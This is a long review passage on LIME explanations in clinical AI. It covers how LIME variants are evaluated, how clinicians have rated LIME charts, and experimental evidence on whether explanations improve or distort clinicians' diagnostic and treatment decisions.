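In their 2025 survey of LIME variants, Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of the methods. Other researchers can't easily check the results of those methods or include them in new comparisons. Many papers therefore compare a new variant only with the original LIME. Papers that include another variant often use S-LIME or BayLIME, because those two have available code.

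Plain LIME is an easy baseline to beat, since its instability has been well known for years. Comparing variants with it also gives a hospital no basis for choosing between them. For example, ALIME and gLIME were both more stable than LIME in tests on breast cancer data, but the tests used different measures, so the results don't show which of the two is more stable.

Knab and colleagues also criticise researchers for choosing measures that confirm the improvement they aimed for. For example, a variant designed for stability may be published with a stability score but no removal test, which could hide a loss of fidelity. They call for a shared evaluation framework for LIME that would test every variant on the same properties, including correctness, consistency between runs, similar explanations for similar cases, and running time.

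## What have clinicians said about LIME explanations?

Clinicians have judged LIME's output mostly in small groups, and their opinions are mixed. Clinicians in a British study said that explanations made them more confident in their diagnoses, but that LIME's charts took too long to read. Researchers have been interested in this question since at least 2020, when Kumarakulasinghe, Blomberg and colleagues presented *Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations on Clinical Machine Learning Classification Models* at a symposium on computer-based medical systems.

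### A British working group on heart attack risk

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, brought clinicians, regulators and data scientists together for four workshops on explanations for medical devices. The group's 2025 paper, *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, reports their views on LIME.

The data scientists trained three models to predict heart attacks from synthetic records of 10,000 people, with 22 variables per person. They applied LIME to the neural network, which was the most complex of the three but had the lowest area under the ROC curve (0.80, compared with 0.90 for a logistic regression and 0.96 for a random forest). The regulators said they would prefer a simpler model if it performed as well, so a hospital following their advice would have had little reason to choose the network.

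The group looked at LIME charts for two patients, each based on 20 runs. The network predicted with 97% confidence that both were at high risk, but it was right about only one of them. For the patient wrongly classified as high risk, LIME listed an age over 75, a weight above 91.8 kg, and a history of atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and stroke. The group considered these clinically valid reasons, and nothing in the chart showed that the prediction was wrong.

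The data scientists found the charts simple, but the clinicians said it would take them a long time to work out how a combination of findings made a patient high-risk. LIME shows each finding as a separate bar, so the reader has to combine them. The regulators had little interest in explanations of single cases. They wanted rankings of the features that mattered to each model overall, and some assurance that clinicians could use the individual explanations safely.

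### Eight clinicians and ten patient records

The same paper reports a pilot study with eight practising clinicians who had not attended the workshops. Each read ten patient records, one at a time, and gave a diagnosis and the main reasons for it. The researchers then revealed the network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. Five of the ten patients were truly at high risk, and the network had misclassified one of them and one of the other five.

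The researchers compared the clinicians' top three reasons with LIME's. The table shows the four high-risk patients whom both the network and most clinicians classified correctly.

| Patient | LIME's top features | Clinicians naming each, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diabetes, angina, weight | 5, 6, 2 |
| 2 | Angina, atrial fibrillation, weight | 7, 2, 4 |
| 3 | Diabetes, angina, atrial fibrillation | 4, 4, 3 |
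| 4 | Angina, age, weight | 4, 4, 4 |

On average, about half of the clinicians named each feature, compared with the 14% expected if they had picked three of the 22 variables at random. But angina and diabetes are well-known heart risks, so showing the same list for every patient would probably have matched about as well. The researchers also ran LIME ten times per patient and counted any feature that reached the top three at least once. This rule favours unstable explanations, because a list that changes between runs includes more features that could match.

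The reasons differed more for low-risk patients. The network relied heavily on the absence of factors such as a history of angina, while the clinicians looked at factors the patients did have, such as slightly raised cholesterol or erectile dysfunction. The network was right about four of the five low-risk patients, and most clinicians had wrongly rated those four as high risk. Disagreement with LIME's reasons therefore didn't indicate that the prediction was wrong.

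All eight clinicians said the explanations increased their confidence, especially when the reasons matched their own knowledge. The majority diagnosis had differed from the network's for six patients, and the clinicians switched to the network's answer for five of them. The network was right about only four of the six, so at least one switch must have been a mistake. The paper describes one such mistake, which the regulators saw as a sign of automation bias. With one mistaken switch, the number of correct majority diagnoses rose from six to nine out of ten.

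The improvement can't be credited to LIME, because the clinicians saw the prediction, the confidence and the explanations together. The choice of patients also made the network look more reliable than it was. Four of the network's five high-risk predictions were correct in the pilot, but only 43% were in the full test. A clinician who followed the network as readily in practice as in the pilot would have accepted many more false alarms.

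### Three readers and twenty ECGs

Neves and colleagues asked a cardiologist with more than 15 years of experience, a resident in geriatrics and a recent medical graduate to classify 20 heartbeats, five normal and five of each of three abnormal types. The readers first answered without help, then saw the beat with its important parts coloured and could change their answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated how useful the picture had been, from 0 (detrimental) to 5 (very useful).

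| Reader | Correct before, of 20 | Correct after | Answers changed | Average usefulness | Pictures rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 14 | 13 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Resident | 13 | 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Graduate | 16 | 17 | 2 | 3.1 | 1 |

The graduate's score of 17 is based on one answer corrected and none changed from right to wrong, but the paper also counts four errors that he left unchanged, which doesn't fit that score. In total, the readers got 43 of 60 answers right before seeing the pictures and 42 afterwards. They changed only five answers, so the pictures had little influence.

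Neves and colleagues do not specify which of their three explanation methods, one of which was LIME, produced the pictures, so the low marks may not apply to LIME. Readers also gave their marks after seeing the correct answer, and those who had just learned that a picture had misled them were bound to rate it badly.

The cardiologist spent just over a minute on each ECG and judged most of them at a glance, as he would in a consultation. The graduate took about two hours in all and looked things up in textbooks. He gave the highest ratings, perhaps because he had time to study the pictures. Even so, all three readers rated the pictures only 2 out of 5, both for overall usefulness and for their potential for training novices.

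Their comments help explain the ratings. The cardiologist said that reading an ECG means applying clear rules to a much longer strip, usually with the patient's history at hand. The graduate noticed that the pictures did not mark the features used in those rules. For example, a clinician assessing a fusion beat compares the lengths of certain intervals with those in a supraventricular beat, but the colours highlighted other parts of the signal.

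Neves and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have found signs of disease that people normally overlook. This is possible, but the classifier recognised fusion beats very poorly, so odd-looking reasons are more likely to come from its mistakes or from the explanation method.

They also distinguish between giving the reader grounds for believing an answer and showing why the system gave it. They conclude that colouring an ECG serves mainly the second purpose. The cardiologist wanted the first, which may be why he could give a low mark to a picture that was informative about the network.

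### Two experts and diabetic nerve damage

Metsker, Magoev and colleagues (2020) gave experts a different task in *Identification of risk factors for patients with diabetes*. They wanted to learn which factors are associated with polyneuropathy, a form of nerve damage common in people with diabetes. They used the records of 5,425 patients from a medical centre in St Petersburg, with up to 31 variables per patient, mostly laboratory tests. They trained each of their classifiers five times on a random 80% of the patients, then ran LIME on every prediction for the remaining 20%.

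An expert in vascular disease and neurology and an expert in endocrine disease independently interpreted the results and removed values they considered invalid. The researchers then dropped any finding that either expert thought contradictory and combined the rest. Kidney disease and eye disease caused by diabetes were the strongest factors for all four classifiers that LIME explained. High blood glucose also raised the predicted risk.

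This procedure makes a list of risk factors more credible to doctors, but it can't test LIME, because the experts deleted the results that might have exposed a problem. If a classifier had learned that a dangerous condition lowers the risk, as in the asthma example, either expert could have removed that finding as contradictory. The published list would then have looked sound while the error remained in the classifier. Metsker and colleagues do not report how many findings the experts removed, which would have been the most informative result.

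Expert review also left one contradiction unresolved. The article names an increased level of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, as the most important risk factor according to a random forest, and attributes it to inflammation. LIME's summary has the opposite sign, with high neutrophils counting against polyneuropathy. The discussion also attributes a low share of neutrophils to inflammation. The models and measurements may differ, but if specialists can find a convincing reason for either sign, their approval is weak evidence that LIME got the sign right.

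### Sixty laypeople and capsule endoscopy

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021) report a larger study using pictures from capsule endoscopy. The 60 participants came from a university and had no medical background, though 54 had studied science or technology. Knapič and colleagues argue that explanations should be simple enough for anyone to understand, but they say a later test should involve physicians.

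The participants decided whether each of 16 images of the gut showed bleeding. They then saw the same images again with outlines from one of three methods: LIME, SHAP or CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility). CIU changes one feature and records the model's highest and lowest outputs directly, without a surrogate model. The feature's importance is the gap between those two outputs divided by the full range of the output. If changing a patch moves the probability of bleeding between 0.20 and 0.90, the patch has an importance of 0.70. Its utility is the position of the actual output within that gap. An output of 0.83 gives a utility of (0.83 − 0.20)/0.70, or 0.90, so the patch as it stands strongly supports a prediction of bleeding.

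Each method had a group of 20 people. These are the averages.

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without explanations, of 16 | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct with explanations, of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations judged correctly, of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Minutes taken | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

None of the three changes in correct answers was statistically significant. The participants already got about 14 of 16 right without help, which left little room for improvement, and any gain could also have come from seeing the images a second time. The comparison between methods is also weaker because Kary Främling, one of the four researchers, publishes the CIU software, and the team had predicted that CIU would perform best.

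In the last part, participants judged whether each of 12 explanations was correct. Five were wrong, so answering "correct" every time would have scored 7. The LIME group scored 8.85, less than two points higher. Knapič and colleagues had checked the explanations against a physician's opinion and hand-drawn outlines of the bleeding. Their test therefore measured whether people could tell that an explanation's outline was in the wrong place, not whether it matched what the network had used.

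Participants' satisfaction with the explanations was a poor guide to how well they made decisions. They liked SHAP's explanations significantly more than LIME's, yet the SHAP group made slightly more mistakes with explanations than without. Satisfaction correlated negatively with the number of correct decisions in the LIME group (rank correlation −0.52) and positively in the SHAP group (+0.48).

### Variants that clinicians have not rated

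There seem to be no published clinician ratings of B-LIME, Sig-LIME, ExpLIMEable or DLIME, although Zafar and Khan intended DLIME for computer-aided diagnosis. It is therefore unknown whether clinicians would notice or value the stability that most of these variants were designed to provide.

Researchers have shown SHAP explanations to larger groups of clinicians. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians each completed eight assessments of whether they understood the SHAP values for a sepsis test. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians each saw one of three kinds of explanation for advice on blood products before surgery. Checking whether people read a chart correctly is more informative than asking whether they like it, and LIME needs such a check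 too.

### What does a clinician's agreement mean?

A clinician's agreement with a LIME chart shows that the explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the classifier, because the clinician can't see how the classifier works. The British regulators still took the match between LIME's top features and the clinicians' reasons as a sign that the network had identified the important risks, though they added that it would need rigorous validation.

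The value of a clinician's agreement with an explanation depends on whether the classifier is sound and whether the explanation is faithful to it, neither of which the clinician can see. In the table, the classifiers predict the risk of death from pneumonia. The sound one relies on age and oxygen level, and the flawed one has learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma.

| Classifier | Explanation | Example of what the clinician sees | What agreement would mean |
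|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | Old age and low oxygen raise the risk | Justified trust |
| Sound | Unfaithful | High urea and low blood pressure raise the risk | Trust in a good classifier for reasons it did not use |
| Flawed | Faithful | Asthma lowers the risk | The clinician has missed the flaw |
| Flawed | Unfaithful | Old age and low oxygen raise the risk | False reassurance |

The charts in the first and last rows are identical, so a chest physician would approve of both. In the last row, that would mean approving a classifier that could send an asthmatic patient home.

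Disagreement is just as ambiguous. If LIME's sampling went wrong and showed "asthma lowers the risk" for the sound classifier, the physician's objection would be medically correct, but the physician would reject a good model because of an error in the explanation.

Clinicians can agree with a faithful explanation of a flawed classifier if the flaw looks medically plausible. The most influential variable in the British group's network was called "angina heart attack", and in the logistic regression it multiplied the odds of a heart attack by about 53. Clinicians readily accept angina as a warning sign, but an odds ratio that large could also arise if some of those entries recorded the heart attack the model was supposed to predict. If so, the model would fail on new patients, whose heart attacks had not happened yet, even though clinicians would agree with its main reason.

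Clinicians can agree more often with a worse explanation method. Suppose researchers show clinicians explanations of 100 classifiers, 80 sound and 20 flawed. With a faithful method, the clinicians agree with 90% of the explanations for sound classifiers and 10% of those for flawed ones, or 74% overall. Two other methods produce explanations unrelated to the classifier. Clinicians agree with 60% of one method's explanations and 95% of the other's, so the second method gets a higher agreement rate than the faithful one.

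| Method | Agreement, of 80 sound | Agreement, of 20 flawed | Total | Sound among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 72 | 2 | 74 | 97% |
| Unrelated, often plausible | 48 | 12 | 60 | 80% |
| Unrelated, nearly always plausible | 76 | 19 | 95 | 80% |

The last method gets the most agreement, but approval of its explanations gives no information about the classifier, since 80% were sound to begin with. Researchers who reported only the totals would recommend it over the faithful method.

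Researchers can avoid the problem by deliberately training a flawed classifier, as LIME's inventors did with their wolves and huskies. They could train one classifier on signs of disease and another on a hospital's marks, show clinicians explanations of both, and count how often they identify the flawed one. This would test whether the explanations help people find a flaw, which a rating can't do. Neither the British pilot nor the ECG study included a classifier with a known flaw.

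The problem is less serious when an explanation only has to show a reader where to look. In *Evaluation of LIME and SHAP in Explaining Automatic ICD-10 Classifications*, Dolk, Davidsen and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to a language model that suggests diagnosis codes for Swedish discharge summaries. A medical coder can read a phrase that LIME marks and decide whether it supports the code. The coder can decide correctly even if the model did not use that phrase, because the evidence is in the document.

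### What do clinicians say they need?

Interviews suggest that clinicians want information that LIME was not designed to give. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports two group interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol. No consultants, the most senior decision-makers, took part.

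The participants judged measurements by what was normal for the individual patient. One nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but quite abnormal for some. LIME's default ranges come from the whole training population, so it would describe that pressure the same way for everyone. A doctor said of the data that "it's all about the trend", but a LIME chart based on the latest values shows only one moment. Developers could add the patient's usual blood pressure, or its change since yesterday, as classifier features, and LIME could then list them.

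Other information may never reach the classifier. The staff described standing at the end of the bed to see how a patient looks and behaves, and mentioned delirious patients who need constant attention. They also had to consider whether a suitable ward had a free bed and enough staff at the weekend. LIME can't show that these things are missing from a prediction, because it assigns coefficients only to the classifier's inputs.

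Clark and colleagues' participants wanted to see brief evidence for each recommendation, with more detail available if they needed it. They worried that a recommendation might bias their judgement, but hoped it could prompt new ideas or point out something they had missed, such as a drug or an abnormal blood test. LIME could help point out an abnormal blood test, which a clinician can then check in the record instead of taking the explanation on trust.

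Mingels and Penders found a similar gap between the people who build these tools and those who use them. Their paper, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (November 2026), is a new analysis of 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use a result and what to do next. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role. They largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors.

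Several groups of clinicians valued evidence that a tool works more than an explanation of how it works. Those in the British workshops cared more about overall performance and regulatory approval than about technical details. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. The participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trusting a system, but they still asked for explanations. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, found clinicians generally positive about AI tools but concerned about how the tools would affect their workflow and their relationships with patients.

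Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues asked Australian critical-care clinicians about explanations that contradict each other, as LIME's and SHAP's sometimes do. The clinicians did not see this as a major concern as long as the alerts were accurate and the explanations fitted their own reasoning. This is practical in a busy unit, but it means choosing explanations by plausibility. If one explanation shows chest pain as important and another does not, clinicians will tend to accept whichever fits the diagnosis they already had in mind.

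Clinicians also want explanations to give causes. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from 24 November, describes a study based on clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would change the result.

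LIME provides neither, and patients can't always act on counterfactuals. The British group also tried a counterfactual method on its random forest, and the changes it suggested for one high-risk patient included being younger. The clinicians pointed out that age, sex and much of a patient's medical history can't be changed, so a useful tool would have to omit such suggestions.

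## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

Few experiments on clinicians' decisions have used LIME. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a randomised comparison that included a LIME group. The 118 participants, who were not medical experts, rated counterfactual images above LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The capsule endoscopy test of LIME also used laypeople.

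The evidence on clinicians therefore comes mostly from other kinds of explanation. A list of features looks much like LIME's output for a patient record, and a heat map looks like its output for an image, so findings about how clinicians react to these formats probably apply to LIME too. Written reasons from a language model are less similar, because they are full-sentence arguments for the advice.

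### Three conditions and some wrong advice

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need clinicians to judge the same cases with no advice, with the model's advice, and with the advice plus an explanation. The difference between the last two conditions is the effect of the explanation. Comparing only the first and last conditions measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. Novak (2026), for example, tested a brain-scan tool that presents its findings together with an overlay showing their location, so the study can't separate the effect of the overlay from that of the findings.

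A test also has to include some wrong advice. Clinicians can follow a model's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance), and an explanation may reduce one mistake while increasing the other. In this invented example, clinicians judge 100 cases and the model is right about 80 of them.

| Condition | Correct when the model is right, of 80 | Correct when the model is wrong, of 20 | Total |
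|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Advice only | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 72 | 7 | 79 |
| Advice with an explanation that exposes errors | 68 | 15 | 83 |

The persuasive explanation makes clinicians follow the model more often, whether the model is right or wrong. They get two more answers correct than with plain advice, so the explanation would look successful in a study that reported only totals. If the model were right only half the time and clinicians reacted in the same way, they would get about 63 of 100 cases right with the persuasive explanation, 69 with plain advice, 70 with no advice and 80 with the explanation that exposes errors.

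Some experiments give participants only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy from one such experiment, but a participant could have scored perfectly by accepting all the advice without thinking.

### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested feature lists that are among the closest to LIME's output, although the researchers wrote them by hand. They recruited 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug for 17 invented patients with depression. Five patients came with no advice, and the other twelve came with a recommendation, which was right for eight and wrong for four. Each recommendation carried the name of a different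 model, so the clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model.

Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice, and clinicians were scored by the rating of the drug they picked. The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation. These included a placebo, which stated only that the system used the patient's diagnosis codes; a feature list, which gave four aspects of the patient's history; and experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. The table shows the average scores. Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice.

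| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference when the advice was right. With wrong advice, only the feature list led to scores significantly below those without advice. The experiment shows that wrong advice lowered scores and that feature lists did not prevent this, but it leaves open whether the lists lowered scores further. Scores with wrong advice were 0.298 without a list (95% confidence interval 0.250–0.345) and 0.262 with one (0.214–0.310), and these intervals overlap widely.

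Overall, clinicians scored 0.356 with advice, almost the same as without it. The recommendations alone would have scored 0.667, so the clinicians must have rejected a lot of good advice. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not familiar with it at all.

*When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021), a letter about the study, argues that even the best systems will sometimes be wrong, so clinicians must be able to recognise and reject incorrect predictions. A feature list gives them little help with this, because the facts on it can be true of the patient whichever drug the system recommends, and it does not explain why those facts favour one drug over another. LIME's coefficients would add the direction and size of each fact's influence on the recommendation, but not a pharmacological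 reason for it.

### Sepsis treatment

Two studies used the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, a doctor saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the system's doses, or the system's doses with a simple display of feature importance.

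The system's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour on its own and 85 ml per hour with the explanation, compared with doses set without advice. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount in both conditions. The explanation therefore had no measurable influence beyond that of the advice. Some doctors commented that the features it displayed did not seem physiologically plausible, which could be one reason. Doctors would probably raise the same objection to a LIME chart that listed features they do not use.

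In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues watched 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud while using the same system on real patient cases. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and made the system seem more useful to them, but did not change how often they agreed with its recommendations.

The recordings showed four patterns of behaviour. Some clinicians ignored the system throughout, while others relied on some part of its advice in every decision. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The fourth group negotiated, accepting some parts of a recommendation and changing or delaying others. For example, a clinician might start the recommended vasopressor but delay the fluid until the next blood pressure reading. Counting agreements and disagreements would not capture this behaviour.

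Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, so neither study can show whether the advice or the explanations led to better treatment, or distinguish over-reliance on the advice from justified agreement with it.

In later work, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) split the information on the screen into eight kinds of cue, such as unusual features of the case, what other clinicians had done, and a suggested plan. They no longer treated explanations as something attached to a recommendation. The researchers interviewed six intensive-care teams and then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex sepsis cases. The cues affected reasoning in different ways, such as helping physicians resolve contradictory findings or leading them to consider an alternative treatment. Physicians valued a cue when it suited the decision they were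 making and added to what they already knew.

By that standard, a LIME list that repeats a patient's obvious risk factors would be of little use, even if completely faithful to the model. The study describes how the cues influenced thinking, so it cannot show that any of them improved decisions.

### Heat maps and biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues included biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) to test whether image explanations protect clinicians from them. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the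 cause. HealthDay (2023) reports that two of the nine had no AI input, to establish each clinician's baseline.

Jabbour and colleagues found that showing clinicians an ordinary model's predictions with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. This gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. Predictions from a biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reduce the harm.

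LIME helped students spot a flaw in the husky experiment, where their only task was to assess the classifier and they looked at ten predictions together. Jabbour's participants diagnosed a patient each time and saw six predictions in all. A bias is much easier to recognise as a pattern across many cases than in a single picture. This suggests that LIME may be more useful to the people who check a model before a hospital buys it than to the doctors who use it afterwards.

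Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which the 2026 imaging review rates as one of the more reliable studies. Each surgeon read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they also had heat maps from SmoothGrad, a saliency method. The gain from adding the maps was about seven more correct readings out of 875, which was not statistically significant.

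### Photographs of skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of explanation formats. They showed 153 primary care doctors 12 photographs each of skin conditions and asked for up to three possible diagnoses per photograph, both with and without AI. Some doctors saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model. The model was right in about 79% of cases.

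In the study, published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026 (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*), the doctors' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without AI. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The data are compatible with anything from a 20-point drop in accuracy to a four-point gain from adding written reasons to the prediction.

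Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient to the model's errors. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who switches from a wrong diagnosis of eczema to the model's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease scores zero either way. Counting how often doctors switched to the model's wrong answer would measure over-reliance better.

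The researchers did count "deferential" participants, who were correct only when the model was correct. This measure has a similar problem. A doctor who ignored the model and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would still get two cases where the model was wrong both wrong 78% of the time, and could then count as deferential.

The comparison with less experienced people is more informative. The researchers gave 623 members of the public an easier task, telling melanomas from ordinary moles. Unaided, they were right about 70% of the time. Written reasons raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the model was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Plain predictions raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6 in the same situations. The written reasons therefore made people follow the model more whether it was right or wrong, like the persuasive explanation in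 the invented example.

The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. Showing the doctors the answer before they had made their own diagnosis increased the share who deferred to it, and the increase was largest when the answer came with written reasons. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

### Marks on brain scans

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a study of bleeding inside the skull, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). In three separate sessions, 125 participants from ten countries reviewed the same 50 patients' head CT scans without AI, with an AI prediction, and with the prediction plus marks on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), drawing on the version published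 in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that 50 participants were radiologists, 75 were other physicians or trainees, and the AI's advice was wrong in 20% of cases.

Gaube and colleagues found that the marks reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding. According to Yesil, correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise the accuracy of a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided to 88%. This figure overstates what the marks would contribute in practice, because it compares marked advice with no AI at all and covers only the cases in which the advice was correct. The marks did not significantly reduce reading time.

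Under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance in this study, perhaps partly because the advice was right four times as often as it was wrong. With 40 right and 10 wrong predictions, someone who rejects 10% of right advice and follows 30% of wrong advice would make four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance. If the model were right about only 30 of the 50 patients, the same person would make three and six. Encouraging clinicians to trust a model more is therefore sensible only if the model is accurate on their own patients.

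The result applies only partly to LIME. A mark on a scan shows the reader where to look for blood, and the reader can then check whether it is there. A LIME superpixel could do the same if it closely fitted the haemorrhage, but it may cover mostly normal tissue.

Melanoma studies also give some support to explanations that point to visible signs. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested a system that marks regions of a skin lesion and describes them in words. Dermatologists trusted it more than a system without explanations and were more confident in their diagnoses. An eye-tracking follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reported more accurate diagnoses.

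### Written reasons for a prescription

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of an explanation separately for right and wrong advice. In the study, 257 medical students in China chose one of five drugs in each of 15 cases, first alone and then with advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. Half the students also saw the model's reasons.

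The reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The net effect depends on how often the model is right:

net effect = 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points

With these figures, the reasons would do more harm than good if the model were right less than 44% of the time. Another version of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points for the same 257 students, which would reduce the net effect to 1.9 points. The direction is the same in both versions, but the size evidently depends on the analysis.

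Explanations made the students more certain even when the advice was wrong. On Khanna and colleagues' scale, where 1 means a student puts all the probability on one drug, certainty rose from 0.840 to 0.886 when wrong advice came with reasons. Explaining wrong advice did 6.6 points of harm when the advice included probabilities, such as "70% drug B, 30% drug A", and 3.1 points when it did not. Strong students who were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most when wrong advice was explained, 12.4 points.

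Khanna and colleagues blame the fluency of the language model, whose reasons sound equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong. LIME's bar charts can also look as convincing for a wrong prediction as for a right one, even without fluent text, as the chart for the misclassified patient in the British workshops showed.

The format of written reasons also affects clinicians' decisions. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer's group, in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format they knew well from practice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster's group that compared local explanations, the kind LIME produces,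 with explanations based on typical examples. Radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice with the local explanations, which were based on features of the image.

### Wrong labels without explanations

Wrong advice can sway physicians even without an explanation. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 invented patients with a rare disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

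In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| Measure | "Highly sensitive" | "Barely sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
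| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The labels clearly influenced the physicians' treatment and beliefs, despite the feedback. But the labels can't fully explain why the physicians thought the useless drug worked, since they also overrated it for patients with the unfavourable label. People tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway.

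Vinas and colleagues gave no explanations with the labels, so their experiment is evidence of over-reliance on AI but not of the effects of explanations. The physicians also knew nothing about each patient beyond the label. In a real hospital, they would have the patient's history and examination findings to compare with the label.

### When is higher trust a benefit?

Explanations often raise trust. In a 2026 vignette study of 275 Spanish health professionals, whether a system provided explanations had a large effect on their trust in it (0.63), while its stated accuracy had a small one (0.10). The effect of accuracy must depend on how far apart the stated accuracies were, so these results do not prove that professionals care little about accuracy. When Cadena-Yanez and colleagues asked professionals directly, they ranked clinical validation above explainability. Professionals' stated priorities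 may differ from what changes their trust.

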